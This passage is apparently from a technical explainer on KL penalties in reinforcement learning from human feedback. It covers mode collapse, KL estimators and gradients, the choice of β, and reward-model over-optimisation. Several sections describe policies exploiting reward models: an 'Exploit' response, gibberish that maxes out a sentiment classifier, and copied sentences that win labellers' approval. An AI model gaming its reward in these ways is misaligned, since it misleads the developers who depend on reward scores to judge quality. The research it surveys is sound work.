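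The claim that RL needs the KL term looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Lambert lists recipes from 2026, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that use no penalty for distance from a reference model. Without it, β is zero and the formula for π* no longer applies, but training still produces useful models. These recipes limit policy updates in other ways, and Lambert notes that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models.

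In the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog version of the paper, one reader objected that a model should often give the single answer that looks best, with no randomness. If users want ten varied answers, the reader argued, the reward should measure variety directly, since staying close to ordinary web text is a poor way to get it. Another reader replied that feedback on hard questions, such as whether an answer is true, may never be reliable enough to optimise fully, which is a reason to stay close to existing text.

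Another objection was that when a model uses a search engine or talks to people, the results of its actions depend partly on the world outside it, so choosing good actions matters more than matching a distribution over text. The authors accepted the distinction and replied that the choice depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

Two training methods with the same theoretical optimum can also produce different policies. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RL on a learned reward model and direct training on the preference data have the same solution under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a policy and reward model that can represent equivalent sets of functions. In practice RL usually does better. They find most support for the explanation that judging a response is often simpler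 than writing one, so learning a simple reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple reward models.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) applies a standard RL technique, estimating the future reward of each possible next token, to the penalised objective. Its algorithm optimised the objective about as well as PPO, and a language model acting as judge often preferred its outputs.

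The equation for J shows that choosing a reward, a reference model and β amounts to choosing a target distribution, which developers can examine before training. Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than the equation supports, since it doesn't establish that RL is a poor way to reach that target. The same quantity is both an average reward and a divergence.

### Why an entropy bonus is no substitute

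In other uses of RL, researchers often prevent collapse with an entropy bonus, which requires no reference model. Entropy, written H(π), is the average of −ln π(y | x) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy always gives the same response and largest when all responses are equally likely. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the KL penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus", among other purposes. Expanding the logarithm, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does in a short proof, shows what else it contains:

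−KL(π, π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y | x) × ln π_ref(y | x)

The second term rewards the policy for text that has high probability under the reference model. An entropy bonus omits this term, which is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every string of tokens the same probability. With an entropy bonus of weight η, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/η). In the three-response example, setting η to 1 gives Exploit a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.50 for the KL penalty at β = 1, because the objective no longer accounts for how rare Exploit is under the reference model.

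The problem is worse with real text, since nearly all of the 10¹¹² possible 24-token continuations are gibberish. Suppose one good continuation scores higher than the others, which all score the same. It would have to score 260 × η higher to be as likely as all the others combined, so the optimum is mostly nonsense when η is large. If η is small enough to avoid this, only the reward model's scores keep the policy away from nonsense, and the annotators' comparisons used to train that model contain few examples of it.

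### How the target itself can lose diversity

The KL penalty prevents complete collapse, but models trained with it often still produce less varied text. A common explanation is that the penalty uses the reverse KL, which Lambert describes as "mode-seeking", where a mode is a cluster of likely responses. If you fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL spreads it over both.

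GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, argue that this picture is misleading for language models. A distribution flexible enough to have two peaks can match both under either direction. They therefore ask whether π* is diverse in the first place. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z(x) and gives their relative probability:

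π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

A small β turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value in common use, the better one is e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely under π*. π* gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that the penalty therefore rules out collapse. But a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is zero for any practical purpose.

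When annotators disagree, a smaller β makes π* favour the majority's choice more strongly. Suppose 60% prefer response a to response b, the reward model captures this exactly, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The reward difference is then ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. At β = 1, π* chooses a 60% of the time, matching the annotators. At β = 0.1, it chooses a about 98% of the time. Without any penalty it always chooses a, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes as ignoring minority preferences.

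Equal rewards cause a different problem. It matters most for verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually earns 1. When r(a) = r(b), the exponential equals 1, and β drops out of the ratio. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.18, another correct answer 0.02, and wrong answers, which earn 0, a total of 0.80.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers | Ratio of correct answers |
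|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.800 | 9:1 |
| π*, β = 1 | 0.364 | 0.040 | 0.595 | 9:1 |
| π*, β = 0.5 | 0.584 | 0.065 | 0.351 | 9:1 |
| π*, β = 0.2 | 0.876 | 0.097 | 0.026 | 9:1 |
| π*, β = 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 9:1 |

Lowering β removes the wrong answers but doesn't change the ratio of the two correct ones. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the same holds for a forward KL penalty. Adding an entropy bonus does change the ratio. Their general formula implies that a bonus with the same weight as the KL penalty takes the square root of every reference probability before rescaling, which would turn 9:1 into 3:1. It would also make gibberish much more likely relative to ordinary text.

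### Experiments and a change to the reward

To test the theory, GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a distribution over 100 tokens with two high-reward regions, one scoring 0.75 and the other 1.0. The reference gave the lower-scoring region more probability. The ratio formula predicts that the preferred region switches at β = 0.132, and in the trained policy it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

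They then asked Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the model used the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured.

This is a stronger collapse than the formula predicts. At the optimum, the two numbers should keep the ratio they had in the starting model, so the less likely one should not disappear unless it was already very rare. The path that training takes offers a possible explanation. In the simplest setting, each answer has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and gradient ascent on average reward changes each logit at a rate of

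probability × (reward − average reward)

In the 9:1 example, the average reward starts at 0.2. The common correct answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144, and the rare one's at 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. The ratio of their probabilities therefore rises above 9:1 while the policy is still learning to avoid wrong answers. Only the penalty pulls it back, with a strength proportional to β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the pursuit of average reward. In its account, the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so.

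GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. The developer sets a threshold for a good score. Among the responses in a batch that reach it, the program picks the one most likely under the reference model as the anchor, z. Every response y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β × ln( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

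Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. In the 9:1 example, the common correct answer is the anchor and still has a reward of 1, while the rare one has a reward of 1 + β × ln 9, or 1.22 at β = 0.1. The extra reward exactly offsets the higher probability that the reference model gives the common answer, so π* gives the two answers equal probability.

When asked to choose 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced the numbers almost equally often and still learned the format. The results on open-ended chat were less clear. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model, then sampled ten responses to each test prompt and counted how many were meaningfully different. The starting model averaged 4.01 and an ordinary RL method 3.88. MARA reached 4.14 with the reverse KL and 4.62 with the forward KL, each with a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward version shows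 a gain distinguishable from noise. A measure based on differences in meaning fell for every trained model, including MARA's. However, a reward model not used in training scored MARA's responses higher than those from ordinary RL.

MARA was also applied to a model that designs drug molecules. On one task, with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But it scored lower on a measure of how many broadly different groups the molecules covered, with 59 compared with 67.

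*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different change, inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the current policy's probability of producing it. Rare good outcomes then receive larger rewards, and without a KL penalty the policy's probabilities become proportional to the original rewards. Adding the penalty moves the policy part of the way back towards the reference model.

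Making rare high-scoring answers more likely is risky when the score may be wrong. Suppose a developer uses MARA with a threshold of 1 in the three-response example, so that Good and Exploit both count as good answers. At β = 5, Exploit's probability rises from 0.03 to 0.25, because MARA cancels the effect of its low reference probability. At β = 0.5, Exploit's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.43, because MARA also removes its advantage in score over Good.

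## How the penalty is estimated, placed and weighted

The formula for π* assumes that training penalises the exact KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. That divergence is an average over every possible response, which no program can compute, so programs estimate it from a sample. The common estimates mostly give similar values, but they can affect the policy very differently depending on where in the calculation a developer puts them.

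The divergence at a single position can be computed exactly, because both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Summing these values over the positions in a sampled response gives an estimate, because it covers only the sampled contexts. This estimate is less noisy than one that uses only the sampled tokens, but it needs much more memory. For 512 responses of 1,000 tokens, storing the reference model's full distribution over GPT-2's vocabulary at every position would take about 103 GB, compared with 2 MB for the sampled tokens' probabilities alone. As a compromise, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes summing exactly over the top few tokens at each position and estimating the rest from one sampled token. Most training code uses only the tokens that the policy sampled.

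### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared three estimators that RLHF programs now use. For a token drawn from the policy, let r = π_ref / π be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. (This r is a ratio, not a reward.) The estimators are

k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The first is the log-ratio from the earlier sections. For the three-token vocabulary, the values are:

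| Token | Policy | Reference | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average over the policy's draws | | | 1 | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation | | | | 0.391 | 0.054 | 0.076 |

An estimator is unbiased if its average equals the true value, which is 0.085 nats here. k1 and k3 are unbiased, while k2 averages about 6% too low. But k1 is very noisy. No single draw gives a value near 0.085, and three draws in ten give a negative number. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true value requires averaging about 2,100 draws of k1 but only about 80 of k3.

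The extra term in k3, r − 1, leaves the average unchanged because its own average is zero: averaging π_ref / π over draws from π adds up the reference probabilities, which total 1. The term also cancels much of the noise, since it is positive where k1 is negative. k3 is never below zero, because ln r is never greater than r − 1.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true divergence was 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 had a bias of 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

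That advantage depends on the policy and the reference being fairly close. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that k3 is not guaranteed to have lower variance than k1. In the earlier example, where the policy cuts a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.001, the true divergence is 0.10 nats. On average, k3 is 0.005 in 999 draws out of 1,000 and 94 in the other, and its standard deviation is 20 times that of k1. If a batch didn't include the rare token, k3 would make the policy look almost identical to the reference.

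### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-based RLHF puts the penalty in the reward, as −β × k1 for each token. The estimate can instead be added to the loss, which the training software differentiates to find how each network weight should change. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model, made this placement popular.

GRPO has no value model. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and the program scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and every token in the response gets that advantage. Suppose a group of four answers to a mathematics problem contains one correct answer, which scores 1, and three wrong ones, which score 0. The average is 0.25, so each token in the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each token in the others has −0.25. The original version of GRPO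 also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.433, which gives 1.73 and −0.58.

GRPO's update is otherwise much like PPO's, with the same clipped ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy. It subtracts β × k3 for every token, and averages over the tokens in each response and then over the group. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and only the penalty changes the policy.

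k3 is an unbiased estimator of the KL divergence and is usually less noisy than k1. But training uses only the gradient of a loss, and k3's gradient may not share these advantages.

### Why an unbiased estimate can give the wrong gradient

Take any quantity f(y) that depends on the policy, and average it over the policy's responses. Changing the network's weights alters the average in two ways. It changes f for each response, and it changes how often the policy produces each response. Writing ∇ for the gradient, and using ∇π = π × ∇ln π,

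∇E[f] = E[∇f] + E[f × ∇ln π]

Training software differentiates the loss on already sampled responses, so an estimate placed in the loss contributes only the first term. An estimate placed in the reward contributes only the second term, because the software treats it as a constant and multiplies it by ∇ln π in the update.

For k1, f is ln π − ln π_ref. The reference model is frozen, so ln π_ref has no gradient and ∇f is just ∇ln π. Its average is

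E[∇ln π] = Σ π × (∇π / π) = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient does not depend on the reference model and is zero in expectation, so the penalty only adds noise. If k1 is in the reward instead, the second term supplies the whole gradient of the KL divergence, as the objective J requires.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked through the other cases. Differentiating k2 gives −ln r × ∇ln π, the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − r) × ∇ln π, whose average is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), the divergence in the opposite direction. This average comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number would leave the estimate unbiased but change the strength of the penalty in the loss by the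 same factor, so multiplying it by zero would remove the penalty.

The problem arises because the samples come from the policy itself. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that when the samples come from a fixed distribution, there is no second term to leave out, and k1 and k3 both give correct gradients for the forward KL when used in the loss.

In the three-token example, the policy gives A more probability than the reference does, so a penalty should lower A's logit and raise those of B and C. The table shows the expected push on each logit when each token has its own penalty.

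| Configuration | Multiplier of ∇ln π | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | −ln r | −0.176 | +0.098 | +0.078 |
| k2 in loss | −ln r | −0.176 | +0.098 | +0.078 |
| k1 in loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in loss | 1 − r | −0.200 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| k3 in reward | r − 1 − ln r | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.022 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty moves this policy away from the reference. k3 is large when the policy's probability for a token differs greatly from the reference's, in either direction. The policy already gives token C too little probability compared with the reference, so a large penalty on that token makes it even rarer.

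With k3 in the loss, the penalty's gradient is close to the correct one only while the two models are similar. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the gradient of the token's log-probability should be multiplied by 4.6, but k3 multiplies it by 0.99. This multiplier can never exceed 1, which weakens the penalty on text to which the reference model gives very low probability. If the policy has instead cut the probability from 0.1 to 0.001, the correct multiplier is −4.6 and k3 gives −99, so a single draw of that token can dominate an update.

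The different gradient also leads to a different final policy. Tang and Munos give the optimum for a penalty on KL(π_ref, π) as π_ref(y) × β / (λ − reward), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example of Plain, Good and Exploit, with each response treated as a single token, this formula gives Exploit a probability of 0.07 at β = 5, 0.79 at β = 1 and 0.89 at β = 0.5. The corresponding values for π* are 0.03, 0.50 and 0.99, so a developer who chose β using the formula for π* would get a different policy from the one they expected.

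Penalties in the loss and in the reward also differ when a response has more than one token. Suppose the policy and the reference give the same probability to an opening word, but the policy's text after that word is very unlike the reference model's. A penalty in the loss applies to each token separately, so it has no effect on the opening word, whose log-ratio is zero. A penalty in the reward discourages the word, because a token's advantage includes the penalties that follow it. Tang and Munos therefore describe token-by-token losses as giving at best part of the gradient, even with k2.

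### Four configurations in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both placements in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They began with a small model of binary sequences for which they could calculate the true gradient. Only k1 in the reward was unbiased, and k3 in the reward had the largest bias.

They then trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, rewarding correct final answers. They used a simple algorithm without a value model, sampled five responses per question, and tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used fresh responses from the current policy.

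| Configuration | Expected gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in loss | That of the opposite KL, token by token | Stable |
| k3 in reward | The correct one minus that of the opposite KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 but not at 1. Since the expected gradient is zero, the instability probably comes from the added noise, which grows with β. The stable Qwen runs performed much like runs with no penalty, as expected from the derivation.

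Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward did better on both sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were unlike the training data. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain in accuracy was 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Only the Qwen results therefore support the claim that a correct gradient especially helps with unfamiliar tasks.

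Another experiment better supports the idea that the gradient matters. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the formula for ∇E[f], so the gradient is correct for both k1 and k3. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way with each estimator for 150 steps at β = 0.1. Both versions beat k3 used only in the loss, and k3 in both places had the best results on the science questions. So k3 works well when its gradient is complete, although using it only in the reward ruins training.

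The reason k1 in the reward beats k3 in the loss is less clear. The same β doesn't give equally strong penalties, because the reward placement adds up the log-ratios of all the later tokens, while the loss placement uses each token's alone. Higher β lowered accuracy in both configurations, so part of the gap may come from how tightly each one constrained the policy. Shah and colleagues found that during training, forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss and entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. They say that neither result explains the difference in accuracy.

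The penalty did not always help. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on fresh responses to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the runs with no penalty did better than those with β at 0.1. Using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward again tended to reduce performance.

It helped more in asynchronous training, where one set of processors keeps generating responses while another updates the policy, so the responses come from a version of the policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and with β at only 0.005. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on all the tests.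 None of the four configurations gives an exactly correct gradient when the responses are old, so theory doesn't predict which should work best.

### Correcting for an older sampling policy

Ordinary training has a milder version of this problem, because PPO and GRPO both reuse each batch for several updates. To estimate an average under the current policy, a program has to weight each sample by the ratio that PPO clips, w = π / π_old, where π_old is the sampling policy's probability. A penalty inside the reward becomes part of the advantage, so PPO multiplies it by this ratio. GRPO's separate k3 term is not weighted this way.

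Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, identified the missing weight and proposed w × k3 as the correction. The correction fixes more than the age of the samples. At the first update on a batch, w equals 1 for every token, so it seems to change nothing. But w depends on the current policy, so it has a gradient of its own, w × ∇ln π. Differentiating the product gives

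∇(w × k3) = w × (k3 + 1 − r) × ∇ln π = w × (−ln r) × ∇ln π

which is the correct multiplier for a single token. The weight supplies the second term of ∇E[f] that a plain loss leaves out.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, adopted the same formula for GRPO. The report's reason is that plain k3 puts an unbounded weight on tokens that have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference, as in the example with a multiplier of −99. The resulting noisy updates accumulate, lower the quality of later samples and make training unstable. DeepSeek also made several other stabilising changes, such as dropping below-average responses from the update when the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated them. This makes it hard to judge how much the corrected penalty contributed.

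Zhang and colleagues' benchmark results have a similar limitation. With Qwen3-4B, one of their methods reached a best score of 52% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against 41% for GRPO. But that method also used different clipping, selected its training questions by difficulty and periodically reset the reference model.

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also criticises GRPO's penalty but recommends a different repair. It proves that k2 in the loss has the same expected gradient as k1 in the reward when the responses are fresh, and it proposes either as the standard choice. It presents this equivalence as new, although Tang and Munos had already derived the gradient of k2. For older responses, it too recommends weighting the loss by w.

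Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems with β at 0.5. Runs with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from runs with no penalty and showed none of the instability that Shah and colleagues saw in larger models. Using k2 in the loss kept the policy's log-probabilities closer to the reference model's than using k3 did, and rewards and response lengths varied less. Both k2 and k3 kept the reward below the level reached without a penalty.

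All these papers agree that k3 in GRPO's original loss does not give the gradient of the KL divergence in the stated objective, but they differ on which gradient to aim for. Liu and colleagues treat a whole response as one action in their proof, but programs usually apply such losses to each token. k2 and w × k3 then both ignore a token's effect on later tokens. Putting k1 in the reward includes that effect, which is why Shah and colleagues prefer it. They left k2 out of their experiments, so the results don't show whether this difference affects accuracy.

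A full correction for older responses would also have to weight each whole response by the product of its token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens had become 1% more likely since the policy generated it, the weight would be about 21,000, compared with about 0.00004 if each had become 1% less likely. A few responses would dominate every update, so developers accept some bias and use token-level ratios.

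### Choosing β

Published values of β vary widely. Ziegler and colleagues used fixed values of 0.1 and 0.03 in some of their runs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models. In the experiments on estimators, β ranged from 0.005 to 1. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the best penalty strength depends on the subject, and mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

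These numbers are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the reward and on whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the reward separately for each prompt but leaves the penalty unchanged. If one answer in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward as much as cutting β to a third would. If four in eight are correct, the advantages only double. The same β therefore penalises drift less, relative to the reward, on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

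Even within one project, β does not fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they chose a target divergence instead and let a controller adjust β during training:

error = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

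With a target of 8 nats and a measured divergence of 12, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips it to 0.2 and raises β by 2%, the most it can change in one step, so one noisy estimate of the divergence has little effect. If the measured divergence is 7.2 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. At the maximum rate, β takes 35 steps to double. The style-task runs had about 1,950 batches, which left plenty of time for larger adjustments.

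A target divergence also removes the dependence on the reward's scale. If every score doubled, the controller would raise β until the policy returned to the same divergence from the reference. The developer still has to choose the target, and a number of nats that suits a 24-token continuation would be very tight for a 1,000-token response.

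## Does staying near the reference prevent exploitation of the reward model?

By choosing β or a target divergence, developers decide how far the policy may move into text where the reward model's scores are less reliable. Early experiments showed that training without this limit can produce nonsense. Later experiments measured how much the limit helps and suggest that it delays exploitation more than it prevents it.

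### What happens without the penalty

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books so that a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews would rate the text as positive. Without a KL penalty, the policy gave the same continuation for every prompt they published, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced slightly more varied gibberish. In both cases, the average score corresponded to a 99.97% chance that the text was positive.

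The Reddit summarisation project of 2020 varied the penalty's weight, β, instead of removing the penalty. The researchers trained several policies against an early reward model, each with a different β, and asked labellers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. As β fell, the labellers' ratings rose and then dropped, while the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising. With enough optimisation, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

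A policy trained to a divergence of 250 nats still gave the gist of each post, but in a strange style. Its summary of a complaint about a broken fridge included "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". The same phrases appeared in its summaries of posts about a roommate and a job. The problem also arises without a learned reward model. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward model.

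### Fluent text can still be bad

The penalty prevents gibberish because gibberish is very unlikely under the reference model. It offers much less protection against fluent text with bad content. A bug that trained Ziegler and colleagues' policy towards low scores is an extreme example. With the sign of the reward reversed, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(−r/β). The first factor is still higher for natural sentences, so the policy wrote fluent text with the content the reward model scored lowest. If the bug had reversed the penalty's effect too, the output would probably have been incoherent. The researchers suggested letting any labeller halt training.

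The penalty also doesn't correct flaws in the human judgements. In the same project's summarisation experiments, policies trained with a KL penalty copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had learned what the labellers chose, and the original GPT-2 also copied sentences at times, so the penalty was unlikely to stop the copying.

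### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring over-optimisation precisely would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6B model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for testing, and trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then trained policies against the proxies and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

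The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β′ × ln d)

where R is the gain over the initial policy, and α and β′ are constants fitted to the data. β′ is not the penalty weight β, which was zero in these runs. The slope of the curve is α − β′ × ln d − β′. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

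d = exp(α/β′ − 1)

At its peak, the gold score is β′ × d. If training continues to about 7.4 times the KL divergence at that point, the formula gives zero gain over the starting policy.

Small changes in β′ move the peak a long way. If α is 1, lowering β′ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak gold score from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves it from a divergence of 20 nats to 106. In the experiments, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β′ fell as the proxies grew, so policies could train further against larger proxies before quality declined. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

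Larger policies did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence from the reference, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying several others, and it cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They tested a related formula, d × (α − β′ × d), more strictly. It describes best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose this second formula using results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. The same number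 of nats can therefore correspond to different amounts of exploitation under different methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to policies leaving the range of text on which the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy might keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length had stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, responses with higher proxy scores would still have higher gold scores on average, although the gold score would rise less than the proxy score.

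Retraining the reward model on new responses addresses this cause directly. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of β′ × d × ln k. In the example where β′ = 0.4, four stages would raise the score at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 4.3. This assumes that α and β′ are the same in every stage and that the distances add up.

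### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence from the reference, but the penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at any given divergence. It therefore had the same effect on true quality as stopping an unpenalised run early.

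The penalised policies did have higher proxy scores at the same divergence. This fits the formula for π*, which gives the policy with the highest average reward at its KL divergence. But that reward includes the reward model's errors, and here the higher proxy scores did not come with higher gold scores.

The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. PPO's clipping also complicates the comparison, because it slows the policy's movement away from the reference model even without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

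Early stopping is useful, but a developer has to know when to stop. In this experiment, the gold model showed where quality peaked. Ordinary RLHF has no gold model, so choosing β well requires new human judgements or some other independent test of quality. Even a gold model may share errors with proxies trained on its labels, and it cannot reveal flaws in the original human judgements, such as a preference for copied sentences.

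### Rare responses with enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a small KL divergence limits the damage from reward errors depends on how common very large errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the reward model's score as the sum of a response's true value and an error. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

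Suppose that under the reference model this probability is t⁻³. A new policy raises it to 1/√t and otherwise keeps the relative probabilities of responses unchanged. The average score rises by at least about t × 1/√t = √t. The KL cost is roughly the new probability times the log-ratio:

(1/√t) × ln( t³ / √t ) = 2.5 × ln t / √t

As t grows, this cost tends to zero because √t grows faster than ln t. If the errors are instead light-tailed and exceed t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the log-ratio is about t. The cost is then about √t, so it grows as fast as the gain.

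| t | New probability of an error above t | Gain in average score | KL with heavy tail, t⁻³ (nats) | KL with light tail, e⁻ᵗ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.22 | 99.9 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0045 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference model 99.99% of the time. Its average score is 10,000 higher, but its true value has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, such policies exist with an average score as high and a divergence as small as one likes. Raising β does not help, because the sum Z(x) in the formula for π* is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Real models have a limited number of possible responses, which keeps Z(x) finite, but their scores can still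 be approximately heavy-tailed over a wide range.

If the scores are light-tailed, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence shrinks to zero. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the average true value without limit. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the true value.

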